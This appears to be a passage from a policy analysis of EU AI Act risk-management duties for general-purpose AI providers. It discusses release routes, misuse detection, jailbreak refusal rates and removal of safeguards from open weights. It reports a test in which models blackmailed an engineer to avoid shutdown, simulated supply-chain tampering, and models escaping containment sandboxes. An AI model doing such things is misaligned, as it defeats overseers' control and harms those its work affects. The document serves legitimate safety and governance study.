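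The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly sorts the risks of general-purpose AI by whether the harm comes from deliberate misuse, malfunctions, or widespread deployment across society. It warns that these categories overlap and do not cover everything. The final Act also moved in this direction. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

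Measuring a model's capabilities is not enough to assess its risk. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that capability alone should not be enough to place a model in the Act's "systemic risk" category, because a highly capable model with near-perfect safeguards might pose little danger. Providers therefore also have to consider how a model might be used. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the Code of Practice for the most capable models combines capability tests with scenarios of how harm could occur. A provider following the Code works through selected scenarios, which is far less work than assessing every possible use.

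The provider can also miss a flaw that nobody thought to test for. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, argued that the lack of an intended purpose and the scale of adoption make future risks unpredictable. They largely agreed with the scholars about the problem but did not conclude that the law should focus mainly on users. Open Future's *Helberger and Diakopoulos on the AI Act and ChatGPT* (2023) reports that they pointed to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, which requires the largest services to reduce broad classes of risk.

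That law now covers part of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the EU gave OpenAI four months to comply, which includes assessing risks related to illegal content, users' well-being and public security, according to *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (The Straits Times, 2026). Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers ChatGPT's search function but not its conversations. This will be a useful test of assessing risks by class, but it won't cover the product's full range of uses.

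### Whether some models already complied

By contrast, two months before the American non-paper, Siegmann and Anderljung thought it "plausible" that some general models from companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI already met many of the draft's requirements for high-risk systems.

They offered no audit or test results, and the remark appears in a passage about how compliance might improve a company's reputation. The "many" requirements could also be those on documentation, accuracy and security, and not include a risk assessment for each high-risk use. The suggestion therefore counts against the idea that the whole package was beyond providers, but it is little evidence that they could do the part that Hacker and his co-authors consider close to impossible.

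Their discussion of customers may be more useful. They imagine a company that uses a language model to summarise candidates' answers in a hiring process. They argue that such a company might struggle to build a compliant product on a non-compliant model, and so might make compliance a condition of the contract. This would make sense if the provider could meet some requirements more cheaply than each customer could. For example, it could describe its training procedure once, and every customer could use the description.

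### The recruiter, the hospital and the birthday invitation

The birthday invitation comes from Hacker and his co-authors, who used it to criticise a different proposal. In February 2023 the Parliament was reportedly considering a rule that would treat generative AI as high-risk unless a human reviewed the output and a person or organisation was legally responsible for it. The scholars imagined busy parents who use ChatGPT and an image generator to make an invitation for their five-year-old daughter's party and send it after a quick glance. Under the rule, both tools would be high-risk, while a propagandist who carefully reviewed a hate campaign could claim the exception.

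This objection to the reported proposal is convincing, but it does not apply to the Council's text. Party invitations were not on the high-risk list, so Marlow would never have had to assess them. The many harmless uses of a chatbot make the model versatile, but they add nothing to the grid.

The recruitment agency's use is on the list, and Marlow could easily foresee it. DLA Piper interprets the draft guidelines to mean that tools that score or rank candidates will typically be high-risk, while tools that only structure CV data or find duplicates may not be. Marlow could change the names on otherwise identical CVs and see whether the ranking changes. The agency would still have to check the results for its actual applicants and jobs.

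Hospital software that suggests diagnoses can be high-risk too. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) places it among the regulated products if its intended purpose makes it a medical device. Marlow could test the original model's medical knowledge, but the hospital then trained its copy further on its own records, so only the hospital can test the version its doctors use.

| Case | What only Marlow can treat | What only the user can treat |
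|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agency | Prejudice in the original training data | Where to set the cut-off, and whether a recruiter reads the rejected CVs |
| Hospital | Flaws in the original model before anyone downloads it | Errors from the hospital's own records, and whether doctors check the suggestions |
| Birthday invitation | Abusive material in the original training data | Reading the invitation before sending it |
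| Scam messages | Safeguards in the model before release | Nothing, since the user is the source of the danger |

Many risks cannot be clearly assigned to either Marlow or the agency. The agency cannot remove prejudice from Marlow's training data, but it may be able to counteract some of it by training the model further or filtering the output. Siegmann and Anderljung call it largely an empirical question how far such changes can shape a model's behaviour. The less effective they are, the more the agency depends on Marlow to reduce the risk.

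The final Act gives both companies duties when they provide high-risk systems. A company that makes someone else's system high-risk by changing its purpose becomes the provider of that system. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the original provider must still define its own system's intended purpose and assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. Hacker and his co-authors would also require developers to cooperate with the companies they have authorised to use their systems, because those companies may lack the information to manage the risks alone.

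## What a provider can see and control after release

The US government based its argument on how much providers can see after release, rather than on how versatile their models are. How much Marlow can see depends mostly on how it releases the model. The recruitment agency's applications pass through Marlow's computers, but the hospital's copy of the model sends nothing back.

### How the release route matters

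The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market whether a company offers it as an API, a download, a cloud service, a chatbot or a copy on the customer's own machines. These routes leave the provider with very different amounts of information and control.

| Release route | What Marlow can observe | What it can stop | Can it withdraw the model? |
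|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Questions, answers, accounts and patterns over time | Single answers, features and accounts | Yes |
| API | The text going in and out, and the paying customer, but not the customer's product or staff | Single answers and customer accounts | Yes |
| API with no data retention | The text while the model is answering; afterwards only billing and volume | Requests that an automatic filter catches at once, and accounts | Yes |
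| Resale through a cloud company | Whatever the contract with the cloud company provides | Usually only what the cloud company agrees to stop | Yes, if the contract allows it |
| Open weights (anyone can download the model) | Downloads from its own page, and what users publish or report | New downloads from its own page | No, since existing copies keep working |

Even with an ordinary API, Marlow sees only part of how its model is used. If the agency sends a CV and asks for a score out of ten, Marlow can guess that someone is hiring, but it cannot see whether a recruiter overrules the score or who gets the job.

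Some business customers want the provider, Marlow, to delete their text as soon as the model has answered. Marlow can then still filter each request as it handles it, but it can't review earlier ones. Four thousand nearly identical friendly messages to pensioners are probably harmful even though a single one is harmless, and Marlow can only notice the repetition if it keeps some record to compare.

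A provider that hosts its model can withdraw it within hours, but may not know exactly who is using it. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received a US government order to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Presumably it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals.

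### What hosted providers detect

Hosted providers find a lot of misuse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). About 52,000 users appealed, and 1,700 of them (roughly 3%) won. The number of bans is a poor measure of danger because Anthropic can also ban people for using Claude from a country it does not serve. The number also excludes any misuse Anthropic did not detect.

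For risk management, how much the provider learns about each case matters more. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 and knew enough about to classify the attackers' techniques. Attackers used 560 of these accounts to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 to move around inside a network they had already broken into. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six.

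Some of those attackers used the chat window and others used the API or a coding tool, and their choice did not correlate with how dangerous they were. An API provider can therefore learn a lot about how people misuse its model. Monitoring a hosted model can supply some of the information that each new round of the Article 9 cycle requires.

Evidence of misuse often reaches the provider late. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, which the company links to Russia, that targeted more than 20 organisations. The investigators could name the kinds of victims, including ministries, embassies and drone makers, and explain how the group's AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it. But the group had already used AI to extract and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data before Anthropic stopped it. In another case, criminals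 stole a customer's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their requests would have arrived under the name of a legitimate customer.

A provider also sees only what people do with its own model. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the company had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. One propaganda operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write video prompts that OpenAI thought were meant for other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that such activity is seldom limited to one platform.

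Providers can make up for some of this by sharing information. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam operation after a lead from WhatsApp. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page says the company uses outside partners and public sources alongside its own detection tools. This weakens the claim that providers "cannot get" the information they lack, at least for hosted models.

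These reports cover crime and espionage, but much of the American complaint concerned ordinary customers. Marlow could learn about those customers without its staff reading their text, by using software that labels each request by topic and shows staff only the totals for large groups. If Marlow found, say, that 3% of its API traffic looked like ranking job applicants, it would have a good reason to test for hiring bias before the next release, but the totals would not show what happened to any applicant.

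### After a download

Providers of open-weight models are largely right that they can't see how their models are used after release. Marlow can count downloads from its own page, but not the copies people pass on. It may hear about the hospital if a doctor writes a paper or something goes wrong, but it will probably never hear from the criminal.

Marlow's control over a downloaded copy depends on what it built into the model beforehand, and some common safeguards are easier to remove or weaken than others. A filter that checks questions and answers is usually a separate program, so a user can leave it out. Training the model to refuse harmful requests changes its weights, but further training can weaken or remove those refusals with far less computing power than the original training took. The hospital might weaken some refusals by accident while training the model to read doctors' notes.

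Removing dangerous material from the training data tends to protect a model for longer, because a user then has to teach the model something new. Someone with the right material and enough patience can still do that.

Marlow therefore cannot manage downloaded copies, but it can still manage the risk of offering the download. It can remove the safeguards from its own copy, test the model without them, and then decide whether to publish the weights. Because it cannot undo publication, it has reason to test more thoroughly before publishing the weights than before opening an API.

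In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the lawyer Fabian Teichmann (2026) argues that duties should fall on whoever controls the model. He sees the Act's lighter treatment of open-source models as an example, because the burden shifts to whoever deploys a model once it is released. The principle is sensible, but it does not explain the exemption very well. The European Commission gives two other reasons, that open models help research and innovation, and that publishing the weights and related information already provides transparency.

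The exemption is also narrow. It frees the provider from preparing technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, and from appointing a representative in the EU. The provider must still meet its duties on copyright and training content. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, even though the provider has no more control over downloaded copies of such a model than over copies of any other.

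### How much of this is Marlow's choice

One reply to the US government is that Marlow is in a weak position to plead ignorance, because much of what it can't see results from its own choice to publish the weights. It could instead have offered only the API, checked its customers' identities, asked them to state what they were doing, and required them to report problems. It could also have demanded regular reports from any cloud company that resold the model.

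This reply works well for the recruitment agency, which already has a contract with Marlow, but less well for open weights. Researchers value downloads because they can examine the model, and the hospital values them because its patients' records never leave the building. A law that required Marlow to watch every copy would in effect ban open weights. Legislators could decide to do that, but they should weigh the loss of these benefits.

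Privacy also limits how much Marlow should see. If it kept everything that passed through its API, it would hold thousands of people's CVs, including those of people who had never heard of Marlow. Teichmann points to a similar tension in the Act, which requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months to help trace what went wrong, though those logs may contain personal data.

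The agency's criteria for ranking applicants may be trade secrets, and the agency would be unwise to reveal them to a supplier that might launch its own hiring product. Large providers also have too much traffic for staff to read, so they depend on software, which makes mistakes. The text can also be ambiguous. A request to rank five CVs might come from a recruiter or from a teacher preparing a lesson on job applications, and Marlow may have to ask which it is.

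Some risks arise only once a customer builds something with the model. *Regulating AI Agents* makes this point about systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. A model provider cannot fully anticipate what will happen when someone connects the model to particular tools in a particular workplace. Better monitoring would let the provider see problems sooner, but someone would still have to manage the risk during use.

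### What the customers cannot see

The US government's remedy relies on customers knowing what the provider doesn't. The agency knows its jobs and applicants, but it knows little about how Marlow made the model.

Hacker and colleagues wanted to put most duties on the companies that deploy and use these models, but acknowledged that these companies would need the developer's data and expertise to meet the Act's rules for high-risk systems on training data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and risk management. Many of these requirements concern decisions that the developer made during training. Many of the companies are also smaller and less technically skilled than the developer.

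If the whole duty fell on the agency, it would have to judge whether the training data were suitable without having seen them. If Marlow replaced the model behind the API, the agency's test results might immediately be out of date. For parts of the duty, the agency could fairly call compliance "technically difficult and in some cases impossible", as the US government did on behalf of providers.

Leaving all safeguards to customers would also make some of them less reliable. *Regulating AI Agents* gives the example of stopping a model from repeating sensitive material from its training data, which the model's provider can do more reliably than hundreds of customers who each build their own safeguard.

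The European Commission accepts that a company may have to document how somebody else trained a model. This happens when a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model there, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway. The second company then counts as the model's provider. It can avoid this duty by choosing a different model.

Under the compulsory cooperation that Hacker and his co-authors proposed, a customer that is also a competitor could demand documents for compliance and use them to copy the product. To prevent this, the scholars suggested confidentiality agreements and non-compete clauses. They also wanted courts to be able to back these with penalties, exempt certain secrets from disclosure, or appoint a neutral expert to decide what each side may see. These tools are familiar from American litigation, so the US government's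 objection to sharing confidential information looks less decisive.

### What the Act makes providers share

The final Act contains a general duty to inform and a more specific duty to help. The general duty, in Article 53(1)(b), already applies. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, Marlow must prepare and keep up to date documentation for companies that intend to build its model into their systems. The documentation must give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* adds that providers must supply this documentation proactively.

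The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists the minimum contents. They include:

- the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of systems it can go into;
- the acceptable-use policy and the licence;
- the architecture, the number of parameters, and the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs;
- the tools and instructions a company needs to integrate the model;
- information about the data for training, testing and validation, including their type and origin and how the provider selected them.

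Marlow already knows all of this, so the duty is feasible. The agency could use this information to look for likely problems. For example, if most of the training text came from American websites, the agency should check how the model handles German apprenticeships.

However, the list omits what the agency most needs, the results of Marlow's own tests. Those go into a separate file that the AI Office and national authorities can see on request. The agency could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without some test results, and the duty's general wording supports that argument. But the duty does not override trade secret protection, which Marlow could cite in response.

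Article 25 goes further, and the 2026 amendments strengthened it. If the agency turned a general-purpose chatbot from Marlow into a hiring tool, the agency would become the provider of a high-risk system and Marlow would have to cooperate, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page. The amended paragraph 2 requires documentation "sufficient to assess compliance", information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. With that access, the agency could run thousands of invented CVs through the system without seeing Marlow's training data.

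Marlow can avoid this duty, though, by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the agency does so anyway, it takes on a provider's obligations without a right to Marlow's help under that paragraph. This is fair to Marlow if it really does not want such customers, but would be less fair if it kept taking their money.

The opt-out does not apply to paragraph 4, which covers a company that builds its own high-risk system on another company's model. The two companies must sign a written agreement that specifies the information, technical access and other help the system's provider needs "to fully comply". The law leaves the details to the contract, so a small agency may have to negotiate them with a much larger supplier. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for some of these contracts.

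Paragraph 4 exempts free and open-source tools but not general-purpose models. If Marlow's download meets the conditions for the open-source exemption, Marlow does not have to give the hospital the standard documentation under Article 53. Yet if the hospital builds a high-risk system, paragraph 4 still seems to require a written agreement between the two, even though Marlow may not know that the hospital exists. The hospital can contact Marlow, but paragraph 4 doesn't specify what happens if Marlow never replies.

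The trade secret protection in Article 25(5) covers paragraphs 2 and 3 but omits paragraph 4, even though paragraph 4 requires disclosure and paragraph 3 does not. This may be a drafting error. These provisions will matter most from December 2027.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The hospital trained its copy of Marlow's model further. Under the Act, a modifier can become the provider of a new model, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than one-third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

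The Commission measures computing power in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are individual calculations. Suppose Marlow trained its model on 10 trillion words with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The threshold is then 2 × 10²⁴. The hospital has five years of notes, at 200,000 notes a year and 500 words each, which makes 500 million words. Computing power grows roughly in proportion to the size of the model times the amount of training text. The hospital is using the same model, so one pass through its notes takes 500 million ÷ 10 trillion, or one 20,000th, of the original computing power:

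6 × 10²⁴ ÷ 20,000 = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

That is about one 6,700th of the threshold. To reach it with a single pass, the hospital would need roughly 33,000 years of notes.

If the hospital neither knows nor can estimate how much computing power Marlow used, the Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed number.

| What the hospital knows | Threshold | Does its 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
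| Marlow used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Unknown, and the model has no systemic risk | One-third of 10²³, about 3.3 × 10²² | No |
| Unknown, and the model has systemic risk | One-third of 10²⁵, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

In this example, the threshold would be 60 times lower if the customer did not know how much computing power Marlow had used to train the model. The hospital would still not become a provider, but a company that retrained the model much more heavily might, only because Marlow had not disclosed the figure. Annex XII does not require Marlow to give customers this figure, though a customer may be able to estimate it from the number of parameters and the approximate amount of training data.

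The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers of general-purpose AI models only in exceptional circumstances. Those who do usually have to document only their own changes and the data they added. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. These rules don't affect whether the hospital is the provider of a high-risk system. It could fall far below the threshold for becoming a model provider and still have to carry out the full Article 9 risk-management cycle for its diagnostic tool.

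The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified a model. If the hospital had trained the model further through Marlow's API, Marlow would have kept control of the weights.

Computing power is a convenient measure because companies can usually calculate it, but it is a poor guide to danger. The criminal used very little to remove the safeguards, so he is far below the threshold, although he probably made the model more dangerous than the hospital did. Because the threshold is only an indicator, the Commission could still consider what he changed, but he is unlikely to submit any documentation.

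The Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change systemic risk. That suggests it expects providers of the most capable models to foresee at least some smaller modifications. If such a provider publishes its model's weights, it would be hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen a user removing the safeguards.

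## Whether the risks can be measured and reduced

Marlow can foresee that someone will strip the safeguards from a downloaded copy of its model. To manage that risk, it would also have to estimate the possible harm and find a way to reduce it. When the US government called the duties "technically difficult", it assumed, without saying so, that existing methods cannot reliably measure or reduce some of these risks.

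That premise is true of only some steps in the work. The table shows roughly how developed the methods for each step were in late 2026.

| Step | What works | What gives only weak evidence | What has no accepted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Listing harms that have happened or that tests have revealed | Asking experts what else could go wrong | Showing that the list is complete |
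| Model the harm | Describing the chain of events from the model to the victim | Estimating each link from crime or accident figures | Putting a probability on a disaster that has never happened |
| Test the capability | Tasks with a result that software can check, such as breaking into a network | Invented scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave | Finding the most a model could do with better tools or more time |
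| Set a limit | Naming a capability that triggers extra safeguards | Forecasting when models will reach it | Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable |
| Take measures | Training against well-understood failures | Training that should carry over to new situations | Safeguards that survive determined retraining of a download |
| Check the measures | Attacking the model and counting how often the attack succeeds | Retesting on cases that resemble the training examples | Proving that no attack will succeed |
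| Monitor | Filtering and reviewing a hosted model's traffic | Reading the model's written reasoning | Watching downloaded copies |

### From a risk to an estimate of harm

Any provider can list risks, but nobody can show that the list is complete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that language models are so general, and are trained on so much data, that developers cannot cover every harmful capability.

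Estimating the harm is harder still. Suppose Marlow wants to know how much money pensioners would lose to scam messages written with its model. The criminal has to send the messages, get them past spam filters, find people who believe them, and collect the money. Marlow can test how convincing the messages are, but it has to guess the rest. (These figures are invented.)

| Link in the chain | Low guess | High guess |
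|---|---|---|
| Messages sent in a year | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share that gets past spam filters | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those recipients who pay | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average loss | €500 | €5,000 |
| Total loss in a year | €500 | €500,000 |

The two guesses for each uncertain link differ by a factor of ten, but the totals differ by a factor of 1,000. Marlow should also subtract whatever the criminal would have stolen without its model. Scams are common, so police and banks have fraud figures that could narrow the range. There is much less evidence for estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

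### What the cyber tests measured

Evaluators can measure some capabilities quite well, and hacking is the clearest case. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

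The institute then built a harder network, called Zero Energy, without the deliberate way in that it had left in the earlier test. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes a fictional research company with three separate domains and protections such as signed or encrypted internal traffic and security software on its machines. Each model started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Its only instruction was to recover a coded form of the administrator's password for the research domain.

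The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

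Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network. If the true rate were only 78%, the model would have had about a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times.

The institute's results are weaker evidence about real companies, because it had switched off the models' safeguards and no security team was watching the network or responding to the attack. A configuration error also let the models reach protected services from the start. But the institute called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", since the same models might do more with better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which is closer to what a provider needs to know about misuse.

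GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also hard to interpret because, as the institute noted, the model might have succeeded with more time or different prompts. Showing that a model has a dangerous capability is therefore much easier than showing that it lacks one. This matters because Article 9 requires the provider to argue that the remaining risk is low.

Tests also go out of date. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy and expected it to stay difficult for some time, but two models solved it in the first round.

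*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, points to a different problem. In one of its test suites, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The newer model is clearly better, but both models solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor predictor of its difficulty for a model. A provider that tested only the easier tasks and assumed the model would fail the harder ones could badly underestimate the model's abilities.

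Even a model that scores well on a test may behave differently in real use. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study of June 2026, warns that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use. The study concerns hackathons in which officials used advanced models to look for flaws in the government's own public code.

### Deciding how much is too much

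A provider can base its risk limit on a model's capabilities. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In August 2026, Astra did well enough in early tests that OpenAI could not rule this level out. By November, OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical, and the AI Security Institute thought the Zero Energy results supported the rating.

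This is a workable limit, although somebody still has to judge whether a target is "hardened" and an attack "novel".

A limit on harm is closer to what the public cares about but much harder to apply. OpenAI's governance framework also defines systemic risk by its consequences, as a foreseeable event that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This definition covers the severity of the event, but a provider would still have to decide what probability of it to accept, which testing cannot determine. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets no numerical limit and requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks before the company releases a highly capable model.

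Limits based on forecasts can fail quickly. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the AI Security Institute tracks how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that AI models can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the time would grow from one hour to just under three hours at the first rate and almost six at the second, so a provider that scheduled its safeguards by the first estimate would have been late.

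### Reducing a known failure

Providers now have good methods for reducing some failures that they can define and measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten such failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training). Each agent took one failure, searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and tried to raise the model's scores on public benchmarks without making it less capable.

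The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer test conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those that 28 experienced researchers developed for the same benchmarks in up to eight hours each.

Technical difficulty is becoming a weak excuse for not addressing failures like these. But Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks for them already existed. Marlow could use such methods to make its model less likely to flatter customers, but the methods would not help it find a failure that nobody had described.

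Training is less certain to make a model behave well in situations it was not trained on. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied invented scenarios in which a model could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being switched off. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of cases in one earlier test, but the rate has been zero for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5.

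In experiments on older models, the researchers first trained the models on examples that resembled the test, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also included reasoning about the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3%. The researchers then tried quite different material, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. About 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that resembled the test.

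The advice also improved results on separate audits, while training on cases like the test did not. A provider could therefore raise its model's test score by training on similar examples, without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Reviewers of a provider's risk management would need to ask how closely the training data resembled the test.

Anthropic's own interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, is more cautious about how well such training carries over. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who found that some kinds of training carry over and others don't.

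A provider also cannot predict the result from its final round of training alone. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical alignment training, but the models adopted different values because the researchers had earlier trained each on documents that described different principles. The hospital, which did not do the earlier training, faces the same uncertainty.

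### Whether the repair holds

A provider can test a safeguard by attacking it. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through has fallen from 41% to 8.5%.

The protection this gives depends on how many times an attacker can try. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once about 59% of the time with ten attempts, but only about 16% of the time if the provider closed the account after two. Real attempts are not independent, and a banned attacker can open another account, so these numbers are only a guide. Still, they show why a provider should combine refusals with monitoring, and why the same refusal rate gives less protection in a model that people can download.

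A model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. The AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra tampered without authorisation with software that other people rely on (a supply-chain attack) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A provider that reported only the refusal rate would give a misleading picture of the model's safety.

Spelda and Stritecky explain why more rounds of attack and repair cannot guarantee that a model is safe. Researchers have built programs that automatically search for text strings that defeat a model's refusals, and some of these strings work on several models. Training on fewer than 100 examples can undo a model's alignment. Filters help, but Spelda and Stritecky cite a formal proof that no filter can catch every harmful output.

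Outside auditors can reduce the risk that a company deceives itself or others about its safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. The second, recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies, would give auditors more access to confidential information, so they would rely less on the company's word. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

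They also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. An annual certificate would suit such a product poorly, so they propose regular in-depth reviews, extra reviews after major changes, and continuous automated checks.

Monitoring can catch some of what the earlier checks miss, but models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Monitoring also uses a lot of computing power. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

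### Measuring how unsure a model is

One proposed way to comply with the AI Act is to attach to each model output an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. A recruitment agency, for example, could then send doubtful cases to a person. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova (2024), in *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI*, argue that general-purpose models should be required to include these estimates because they would help providers with risk management, accuracy and human oversight.

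A common method is to train several versions of a model on the same data, each from a different random starting point, and see whether they agree. If M versions give the probabilities p₁ to p_M, the calculation is:

mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) ÷ M

variance = ((p₁ − mean)² + (p₂ − mean)² + … + (p_M − mean)²) ÷ M

Suppose five versions estimate the probability that an applicant has a work permit at 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.7. The mean is 0.7 and the variance is 0.068. For another applicant, all five estimates are 0.7, so the mean is the same but the variance is zero. The agency should check the first applicant's papers more carefully because the estimates differ.

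Marlow used 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its model, so training five versions would take about 3 × 10²⁵. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the Commission added the five training runs together, Marlow would take on the stricter duties because it had tried to make its model more reliable. This is the dilemma in the paper's title. Lawmakers could fix it by leaving computation used to improve reliability out of the total.

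With another method, the provider trains only one model but randomly switches off parts of it each time it answers. The provider runs the same question 10 to 50 times and compares the answers, so each reply takes 10 to 50 times as much computation. Some methods need only about 10% more computation, but they rely on assumptions that limit them to certain tasks, such as sorting items into categories.

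Likely errors are also harder to detect in general-purpose models, and no change in the law would remove that difficulty. Two versions of a chatbot may give the same advice in different words, or opposite advice in words that differ only by a "not", so software cannot measure disagreement just by comparing the text. Versions trained on the same data may also agree on a wrong answer. Valdenegro-Toro and Stoykova report that large language models often express similarly high confidence in right and wrong answers.

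A model's uncertainty is also a poor measure of misuse risk. When the criminal asks for a persuasive scam message, the danger is that the model will write a good one. A reliable confidence score would help the agency and the hospital, but it would do little to protect the pensioners.

### When a test result stops a release

Imperfect tests can still change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said the company was slowing its work because of a security incident involving its models and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests.

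OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes controls for the research, staff use and public release stages. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to continue.

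OpenAI tested the containment by using its strongest models to attack it. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defences before it resumed training, so the exercise was a small-scale example of the Article 9 cycle of identifying risks and reducing them.

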